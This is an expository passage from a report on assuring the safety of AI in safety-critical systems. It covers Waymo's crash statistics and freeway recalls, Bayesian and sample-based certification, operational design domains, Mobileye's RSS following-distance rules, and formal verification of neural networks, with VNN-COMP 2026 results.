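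Waymo has also replayed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes caused by human mistakes, but a sample of human crashes can't include one that only a machine would cause. In 2023, for example, a self-driving car from another company, Cruise, stopped on top of a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

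The public may want driverless cars to be far safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that cutting Germany's roughly 3,200 annual road deaths to 320 would still be a disaster if driverless cars caused them. They think driverless cars might have to be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Demonstrating a hundredfold improvement, to about one death per ten billion miles, would take 30 billion miles without a death. In *From the road* (2026), Waymo put its total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so it drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, 30 billion miles would take about 150 years.

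### What knowledge of the design adds

Aircraft nevertheless get certified, and their safety record is excellent. Littlewood and Strigini's even odds apply when all we know about a system is that it hasn't failed, but aviation engineers also understand the design. Bloomfield and Rushby combine that knowledge with test results using a method called Conservative Bayesian Inference.

Let *c* be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the system contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. With probability 1 − *c* there is such a fault, and nobody knows how often it would cause trouble. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would still pass a test lasting *n* hours. If it fails at a constant rate, it would survive a further *kn* hours with probability *x*ᵏ. After a clean test, the chance that the system survives those further hours is therefore

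$$\frac{c+(1-c)\,x^{1+k}}{c+(1-c)\,x}$$

The denominator is the chance of passing the test, and the numerator is the chance of passing the test and surviving afterwards. Since *x* is unknown, the assessor uses the value that gives the worst answer, which makes the method conservative. That value is an intermediate one, because a fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up in the test, and one that almost never causes a failure can do little harm in the period ahead.

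With *c* at 95% and *k* at 10, the worst value of *x* is about 0.78, and the formula gives a 96.4% chance of another 10*n* clean hours. Someone with no prior knowledge would put that chance at only about 9%. When Bloomfield and Rushby say that *n* clean hours can support a prediction for the next 10*n*, they are assuming prior confidence of this kind. The table gives worst-case results for three levels of prior confidence.

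| Confidence before testing that there is no fault | Chance of another *n* clean hours | Chance of another 10*n* clean hours | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 10% | 48% | 16% | 10% |

Most of the final confidence comes from the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no faults. An assessor who starts at 95% could, without any testing, promise a 95% chance of operation without failure, because a system with no faults never fails. Testing adds a few percentage points, and adds more when the promise covers a shorter period.

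Bootstrapping uses those shorter periods. An aircraft type might need to fly a billion hours over its lifetime without a catastrophic failure, but the few aircraft that enter service in the first year might fly only 100,000 hours between them. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing is enough to support that year, and ten copies can complete it in six weeks. If the first year also passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours can support the next million, and so on as the fleet grows.

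Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when engineers have good reason for their prior confidence. He also points out that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but reply that the risk must be tolerable from the first day, and that experience then lowers the estimate further. This reply works only if the initial 95% is justified; otherwise, the first passengers and the people living under the flight path are effectively test subjects.

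Assessors can rarely justify that prior confidence in a trained network. A developer who measures two missed signs in 10,000 already knows that the network has faults, so *c* is zero and the method gives no guarantee. An assessor could start from a weaker prior belief, such as confidence that the network causes a dangerous failure less than once in a billion hours. But that belief would need support from something other than testing, and little such support exists for an opaque network. The method is better suited to a simple guard.

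### Certifying a network from samples

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), by Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposes certifying networks statistically, without looking inside them. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability, *δ*, and the range of disturbances the network must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then tests whether the network's failure probability is below *δ*.

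The test makes many randomly disturbed copies of an image that the network classifies correctly. For each copy, software records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the software uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. It repeats this for many images and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far that average may be from the true value.

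Levy and Perl's example is an automatic braking system with *δ* at 10⁻⁹. They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples are necessary for 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. For *n* independent values between 0 and 1, the inequality says that the true average exceeds the measured one by more than *t* with probability at most

$$e^{-2nt^2}$$

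Even if the measured failure rate is zero, *t* can't be larger than 10⁻⁹. Setting the expression equal to 0.01 gives *n* = ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At the same confidence, the zero-failure bound needs ln(100)/10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 × 10⁹ images. At a million images a second, the test would take 77 minutes instead of 73,000 years.

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many trials because it allows for values that vary as much as the range from 0 to 1 permits, while values that average one in a billion barely vary. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could make developers abandon networks that are safe enough. The zero-failure bound avoids this problem, but every trial must have a plain pass or fail result, and none of the 4.6 billion trials can fail.

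Those trials would also have to be independent scenes. A computer can easily make 4.6 billion disturbed copies of 1,000 photographs, but the result applies only to disturbed versions of those photographs. It also leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses in an undisturbed picture, because the procedure starts from images that the network already gets right.

The bell curve adds a further assumption. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, where an ordinary sample contains no data. Levy and Perl report that the method's estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true value in one exhaustive check on a language model. That is close enough for many purposes, but the error is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹. They also acknowledge that language model scores often fail the bell-curve test when the disturbances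 are typing errors, which removes the formal guarantee. They suggest conformal prediction, which a later section covers, as one possible replacement.

The units in the braking example also don't match. Its target, taken from aviation, is 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the test measures a probability per image. A camera that supplies ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so 10⁻⁹ per image could mean a failure every 28,000 hours.

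Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measured results for it. Their division of labour is still useful because it makes an authority state publicly how much risk it accepts, and anyone can repeat the test against that number. The approach would work much better for modest targets. With *δ* at one in 1,000, even Hoeffding's inequality requires only 2.3 million images, and the zero-failure bound requires about 4,600.

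### What the figures assume

All these calculations assume that the trials represent the conditions in which people will use the system. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the tests must come from an accurate profile of real use, and that driving or testing "randomly" isn't enough. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, so the average depends on where the cars drive. None of the five areas in Waymo's analysis has much snow, so we can't tell from the record how the cars would perform in snow.

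Small samples can also produce impressive results by chance. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time.

Someone also has to decide correctly what counts as a failure. If people mislabel one test image in 10,000, they can't use those labels to measure an error rate of one in a billion. Crashes are easier to recognise, but deciding which ones to count still requires judgement. The IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and estimated that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police.

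Waymo's crash figures exclude crashes in which nothing touched its car. This makes the comparison with human drivers fair, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. But a Waymo could stop in a dangerous place and cause two other cars to collide without adding to Waymo's crash rate. A robotaxi that holds up a fire engine doesn't appear in the figures either, unless somebody crashes. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

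Counting every contact has the opposite drawback. In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of a Waymo that had already slowed to about 5 mph. He struck the side of the Waymo and later died. Police said nobody was at fault, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026). A count that ignores fault would include this as a fatal crash involving a driverless car, though it is hard to see what the car should have done differently.

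The system also has to stay the same, and software updates change it. In federal filings that Platform Aeronaut reproduces as *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), Waymo lists its software as Version 10 in January 2026 and Version 11 in July. The 271.3 million miles therefore cover different versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the record would leave too few miles for each version, and points out that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking across manufacturers. Pooling is a sensible way to measure what the service has done so far, but Waymo relies on a separate assessment before release to decide whether a new version is safe.

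Strictly speaking, a new software version starts with no miles. This matters more for deaths than for injuries. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo's fleet drives about 17 million miles a month. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, against 11 at Waymo's past rate, so a new version that drove no better than people would be detectable within weeks. But a month without a death would show only that the death rate is below about 180 per billion miles, which is about 16 times the human rate. If the company updates its software every few months, no single version will drive enough miles to show that its death rate is as low as the human rate.

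Miles driven before an update can still count as evidence if engineers have good reason to think the update made nothing worse. With conventional software, they can often trace which functions a change affects, but retraining may alter every parameter in a neural network, and a network that improves at junctions may get worse at roadworks. Levy and Perl propose repeating the whole test after each significant update, which is practical if the target is modest and the test runs on a computer. A later section covers how regulators approve updates.

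Updates can also make a system safer. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps running in the meantime. An operator that stopped updating its software to keep its operating statistics valid would lose that benefit.

Finally, the world and the way people record it have to stay the same. Federal crash-reporting rules changed in June 2025, partway through Waymo's record, and Waymo (2025) had to explain in its *Safety Impact Data Hub Release Notes* how it handled the change. Bloomfield and Rushby add that exposure to attackers also changes over time. A fleet may drive for years before anyone seriously tries to break into its software, and the miles driven before then don't help estimate what would happen in an attack.

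## Writing down the limits of operation

A crash record applies only to the conditions in which it was collected, and a proof applies only to the conditions it assumes, so somebody has to write those conditions down. For a road vehicle, the operating envelope describes the surroundings in which it may drive and sets rules for how it must behave there.

### Describing the surroundings

The term "operational design domain" began in the car industry. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) quotes the definition in SAE's J3016 standard. The definition covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

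The vocabulary comes from two other standards, PAS 1883, which the British Standards Institution published in 2020, and ISO 34503, a similar international scheme that followed in 2023. Both sort conditions into the groups below. The limits in the last column are invented examples for a city taxi.

| Group | What it covers | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | road types, junctions, tunnels, signs, roadworks | city streets only, no closed lanes |
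| Environmental conditions | rain, snow, fog, light, radio and satellite reception | less than 7.7 mm of rain an hour |
| Dynamic elements | traffic density, other road users, the vehicle's own speed | at most 60 km/h |

Neither standard specifies what the limits must be. A developer could comply fully with ISO 34503 and describe a domain consisting of one car park in dry weather.

Limits also depend on each other. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish the list of parameters and their ranges from the relations between parameters, some of which they consider almost impossible to define in advance. Fog and speed are an easy case. Suppose a car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². To stop for a stationary obstacle that it first sees 60 m ahead, its speed *v* must satisfy

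$$0.5v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 4}\le 60$$

which gives at most 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. At 30 m/s it would need 127.5 m. A document with one maximum speed and one minimum visibility would either forbid fast driving on clear days or permit it in fog.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use hazards to decide which conditions belong on the list. Their example is a system that parks a car with nobody inside and must not hit a pedestrian while moving. They list the abilities the car needs and the conditions that could weaken each one. Detecting an obstacle depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting and the angle of the sun, while braking depends on whether the road is wet, snowy or covered in gravel. This lets a reviewer see why each limit is there, but the method finds only conditions that somebody thinks to connect with a hazard.

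### Leaving the domain safely

A car that reaches the edge of its domain needs somewhere safe to stop. J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Some automated cars can ask a human driver to take over, but a robotaxi has to reach that state without one. Its software measures conditions, compares them with the limits, and picks a manoeuvre, such as taking the next exit or pulling onto the shoulder. Stopping in a live lane is a last resort, particularly in fog, because the driver behind may not see the car.

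All this has to begin before the car crosses the limit. Suppose the car in the fog example is travelling at 30 m/s as it approaches a fog bank with 60 m visibility. Slowing to 20 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 125 m, plus 15 m for the reaction time, so the car needs warning of the fog at least 140 m before reaching it.

Detecting a hazard in time is not enough if the system then responds wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo describes the event in a recall filing for 3,791 vehicles, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The same day, while it developed a permanent fix, the company used weather controls and map changes to narrow its approved scope of operation,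 excluding more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, faster road. Checking a forecast and a map before a car sets off is much easier than judging the depth of floodwater from a moving car. The drawback is that the service also avoids roads that turn out to be dry.

### Deriving the domain from data

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose deriving the domain from recorded operations instead of having experts write it first. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured conditions. Defining the domain as the smallest convex shape around all the acceptable points can include conditions that don't belong. If a drone has flown in strong wind without rain and in heavy rain without wind, the shape also includes moderate wind with moderate rain, which nobody has tried.

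Their method instead puts a small hill of "affinity" around each acceptable point. With a single parameter, the hill around a recorded value *xᵢ* is

$$\alpha_i(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2s_i^2}\right)$$

where *sᵢ* is the hill's width, which the method sets from neighbouring points. It then combines the hills:

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A condition belongs to the domain if *α* reaches a threshold. Suppose a drone has flown safely in winds of 8 and 10 m/s, both hills have a width of 1 m/s, and the threshold is 0.5. A wind of 9 m/s gets 0.61 from each hill and 0.85 overall, so it is inside the domain. A wind of 12 m/s gets 0.14 overall and is outside. If the data also contain conditions marked as unacceptable, the method shrinks the nearby hills until all of those conditions fall outside.

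Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and on a real aviation case. They prove that the shrinking always ends and that, under stated assumptions, the volume of the derived domain converges as data accumulate. The order of the records doesn't affect the result, so an auditor with the same records and settings would get the same domain, whereas a committee of experts might not.

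The method treats the parameters near each point as independent, and more data won't necessarily remove the resulting error. It uses held-back records to set the threshold, aiming to wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of acceptable conditions. A more serious problem is that this target doesn't limit how many dangerous conditions the domain wrongly admits. The method guarantees only that the domain excludes the unacceptable points already on record. Experts also still have to judge which records to label acceptable.

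Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also learn limits from data, using simulated drives to refine the boundaries of their parking system's domain. Two of the rules they print as an illustration contradict each other, which shows why a person should read the result. Under the same lighting and visibility, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, and the next puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is little rain, so a car driving at 60 km/h on a dry day is both inside and outside the domain.

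### Rules of behaviour

A car can be on the right road in the right weather and still drive too close to the car in front. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, wrote mathematical rules for such situations and called them Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

The best-known formula gives the minimum following distance. Suppose the lead car, travelling at *v_f*, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at *b_max*. It stops after *v_f*²/(2*b_max*). The car behind, travelling at *v_r*, takes *ρ* seconds to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating at *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b_min* or harder. To avoid a collision, the gap at the start must be at least

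$$d=v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Take both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² by the car behind and at most 8 m/s² by the lead car. Then

$$d=15+0.25+\frac{31^2}{8}-\frac{30^2}{16}\approx 79\ \text{m}$$

In this worst case, the rear car is faster than the front car until it stops, so the gap is smallest at that point, and 79 m is enough. If the rear car can always brake at 6 m/s² or more, 39 m is enough. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

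| Change to the assumptions | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 39 m |
| Rear car manages only 3 m/s² | 119 m |
| Rear car takes 1 s to respond | 103 m |
| Lead car can brake at 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| Lead car hits something and stops dead | 135 m |

Every row uses the same algebra, so the guarantee depends mostly on the chosen numbers. If a car keeps a gap of 39 m because its developer assumed braking of 6 m/s², but its worn tyres allow only 4 m/s², it can hit the stopped lead car at about 64 km/h.

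Developers have a reason to choose optimistic numbers, which allow shorter gaps between cars. If every car is 5 m long, a lane moving at 30 m/s carries about 1,280 cars an hour with 79 m gaps and about 2,450 with 39 m gaps. Other drivers will also move into a 79 m gap.

RSS has similar rules for the distance to the side, and it requires caution where something blocks the view. A car must give up its right of way if another driver fails to yield, and it must avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following the rules never causes a crash, as long as it senses its surroundings correctly and other vehicles stay within the assumed bounds.

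This promise covers who is to blame for a crash, while a passenger might care more about whether one happens. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that nobody can promise to prevent every crash because, however well it drives, a car boxed in on all sides can't stop a neighbouring car from swerving into it.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), by Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast, raises a more practical problem. How hard a car can brake depends on its tyres and on the slope, bend and surface of the road, and the car behind can't inspect the lead car's tyres. A single set of worst-case numbers for all roads would require enormous gaps between cars. The paper suggests dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into smaller sets of conditions, each with its own numbers, though the car then has to detect which set applies. A later section returns to these micro-ODDs.

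Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulation to set the numbers, but the standard IEEE 2846 (2022) leaves the values open and identifies only what developers need to make assumptions about in other road users' behavior. The formula also takes the gap and both speeds as given. Mobileye handles sensing errors separately, using statistics, and combines several sensing systems, which raises the independence problem from the previous sections.

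### What a written envelope misses

Even a short list of conditions can combine into many situations. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divide headlight brightness, daylight, rain, fog, snow and speed into bands, which gives 1,350 combinations. Nobody will think through all of them, and some conditions won't be on the list at all. One of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 followed a collision that may have involved such a condition. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. A list could easily include police directing traffic but omit the case where the officer is obstructed.

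A cautious author can write that anything not on the list is outside the domain, so that the definition covers every case. The car still has to detect when it has met something unlisted, and a network may misclassify it with high confidence as something familiar.

Other limits are clearly defined in meteorological terms, but a car cannot check them while driving. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance count rain as heavy from 7.7 mm an hour. A typical rain gauge registers rain in steps of 0.2 mm, so at that rate it takes 94 seconds to register one step, and a car moving at 30 m/s travels 2.8 km in that time. Their formal description includes a function that gives the value of every condition at each time and place, which is much easier to write down than to build. A developer can choose a measurable substitute, such as the detection range of the car's laser scanner, but then has to show that the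 substitute gets worse whenever the rain becomes dangerous.

Some rules also depend on words that nobody can turn into a formula. "Do not hit a pedestrian" doesn't make clear whether the word covers a cyclist pushing a bicycle, a person lying in the road, or a worker leaning out of a digger. A law can settle such cases in more words, but a network has to learn them from labelled images, as with Pai's No Entry signs. A rule against hitting any object above a certain size avoids the word, but it makes the vehicle brake for cardboard boxes. It also doesn't help with predictions, which require distinguishing a pedestrian on the kerb, who may step out, from a lamp post.

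### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its recall filing from the following June, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026 in which its cars failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove past them into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures.

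On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says its software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles. On 16 June, it began updating the software so that cars would recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority over other hazards and slow down when they might be in one. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

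The problem came back between 1 October and 6 November, when *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents. Citing the recall notice, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

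California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman spoke of "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. He cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. He noted that these incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame entry to 5 November, but KQED's account fits 9 November better.

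The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had allowed them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. City rides continued. On 19 November the company filed two recalls, each appearing to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall concerning closed freeway lanes still had no final remedy at the end of the month. Waymo had already finished the update for the second recall, which concerned officers directing traffic by hand, on 6 November.

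Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but the recall filings and the reports on them describe at least 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones since April. Because none led to a crash, none would appear in the crash statistics discussed in the previous section, even though people were working in some of those lanes.

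PAS 1883 lists roadworks, and Waymo had been correcting its cars' handling of them since April. The case mainly shows that the cars couldn't reliably detect a condition that was already listed. A closed lane is also hard to define, because the row of cones that people see as a barrier is geometrically a set of small objects with gaps wide enough to drive through. The cars drove through such gaps in May.

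Better detection might not have been enough, though. Waymo's explanation uses "and/or", so some cars may have recognised the construction zone and entered it anyway to avoid another hazard. If they did, the software ranked two conflicting rules of behaviour wrongly, though each rule could have been correct on its own.

According to Potter, the DMV wants evidence that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens freeways to Waymo. In the meantime, Waymo has replaced "stay out of closed lanes" with "stay off freeways". The new limit is crude and rules out many useful routes, but a car can check it against a map.

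Officials can supply some finer limits in the same form. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary zones around public safety incidents, which driverless cars must leave or avoid. Similar zones could have covered the closures in Phoenix, because road authorities had planned them in advance. They would have helped much less with the police traffic break, because it moved along the freeway with the patrol cars.

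## Proving properties of a trained network

Once a limit is written down, a developer can try to prove that a trained network stays within it. This always means proving that every input in one specified set produces an output in another. For example, a collision-avoidance network might have to satisfy the rule "if the other aircraft is directly ahead, never report that the way is clear". A proof of this covers every combination of distance, angle and speed that meets the condition, including those that rarely occur.

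### A network small enough to check by hand

A network consists of neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input, two such neurons and the output

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

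Suppose the property is that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* lies between −1 and 1.

The quickest method, interval arithmetic, sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both *x* and −*x* range from −1 to 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range contains every value the network can produce, but it is too wide to prove the property. The sum could reach 2 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic can't rule that out because it doesn't track that the two neurons share an input.

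Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem. For *x* from 0 to 1, the second neuron gives 0, so the sum lies between 0 and 1. For *x* from −1 to 0, the first neuron gives 0, so the sum again lies between 0 and 1. The two halves cover every allowed input, so the property holds.

There is also a way to prove it without splitting. If a neuron's total *z* ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

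$$\alpha z\;\le\;\text{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

where *α* can be any number from 0 to 1. With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, the upper line is (*z* + 1)/2. The sum is therefore at most (1 + *x*)/2 + (1 − *x*)/2, in which *x* cancels and leaves exactly 1. This technique is called linear bound propagation. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe it as the basis of the best current verifiers, which tune each *α* to make the final bound as tight as possible.

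The lines are still approximations. When *z* is 0, the upper line allows an output of 0.5, although the ReLU gives 0. In a deep network, later layers can magnify such gaps until the final bound is too loose to prove the property. The verifier then uses a procedure called branch and bound. It splits the problem into cases, either by dividing the input range or by treating positive and negative totals at a neuron separately. When the sign of a neuron's total is fixed, the neuron is exactly linear and adds no further error. The verifier computes new bounds for each case and splits again where they are still too loose. It stops when it has proved every case or found an actual input that violates the property.

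### Why the problem is hard

Every neuron whose total can be positive or negative may need a split, so *n* such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete, so a method that is always fast is unlikely to exist. Nobody knows such a method for any of the many NP-complete problems, and a fast method for one would solve all the others quickly too.

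Their proof turns a well-known kind of puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "A or B or not C". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ be the values of a clause's terms. A single ReLU can evaluate the clause:

$$y=1-\text{ReLU}\bigl(1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\bigr)$$

This gives 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The results for *n* clauses add up to *n* only if all the clauses are satisfied. To prove that the total never reaches *n*, a verifier has to show that the puzzle has no solution. A few more neurons handle inputs that are neither 0 nor 1.

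Showing that a property holds is harder than showing that it fails. A single bad input is enough to show a failure, and anyone can check that input by running the network once. To show that the property holds, the verifier may have to work through an enormous number of cases, and an outsider has no equally quick way to check the result.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and practical cases are often easier. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 in the latest round.

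### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that recommends turns to a drone so that it avoids other aircraft. The system had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 small networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and recommends the option with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but simulations can't rule out a bad recommendation between the simulated cases.

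The table shows what Katz and colleagues found for ten properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" (two properties) | 42 each | proved | 11 hours |
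| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| Four other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | proved | 5 to 50 hours each |

The violation after a weak left turn was a real defect in which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already suggested this disagreement, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

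The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so a drone that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. The written property was wrong, which is a failure of validation. The verifier couldn't have detected this error, but its counterexamples gave people a reason to recheck the property.

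None of these results shows that a drone following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that for later work, because it requires a model of how both aircraft move.

The competition still uses the ten properties, which make 186 cases across the 45 networks. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases, including the five that had produced no answer in 2017, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

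### What current tools can prove

The competition's organisers run the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A case counts as solved if, within the time limit, the tool proves the property or finds an input that violates it. The 2026 winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, processing many branches in parallel on a graphics processor. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

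Nearly a third of the cases concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved all of these. Its share of solved cases falls to 91% when they are excluded. A deliberately basic baseline tool solved 46% of the full set. The table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results for some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
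| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 100% |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 80% |
| Image classifiers, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 100% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 45 | 80%, all violations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 61.5% |

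As the table shows, size is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. This leaves most neurons firmly positive or firmly negative, so few of them need splitting. Vision transformers are hard to verify because they use the attention mechanism found in language models, which involves functions that are more difficult to enclose between lines. The benchmark uses transformers with only two or three layers because larger ones were too hard for the verifiers.

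The percentages don't indicate how often a proof would succeed on an ordinary image, because the designers of several benchmarks removed the cases that a simple method could already prove. The results also reflect expert tuning. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the 2025 round chose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public.

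Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN gave one such answer, on a benchmark whose designers had planted hidden counterexamples to catch these errors. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94.

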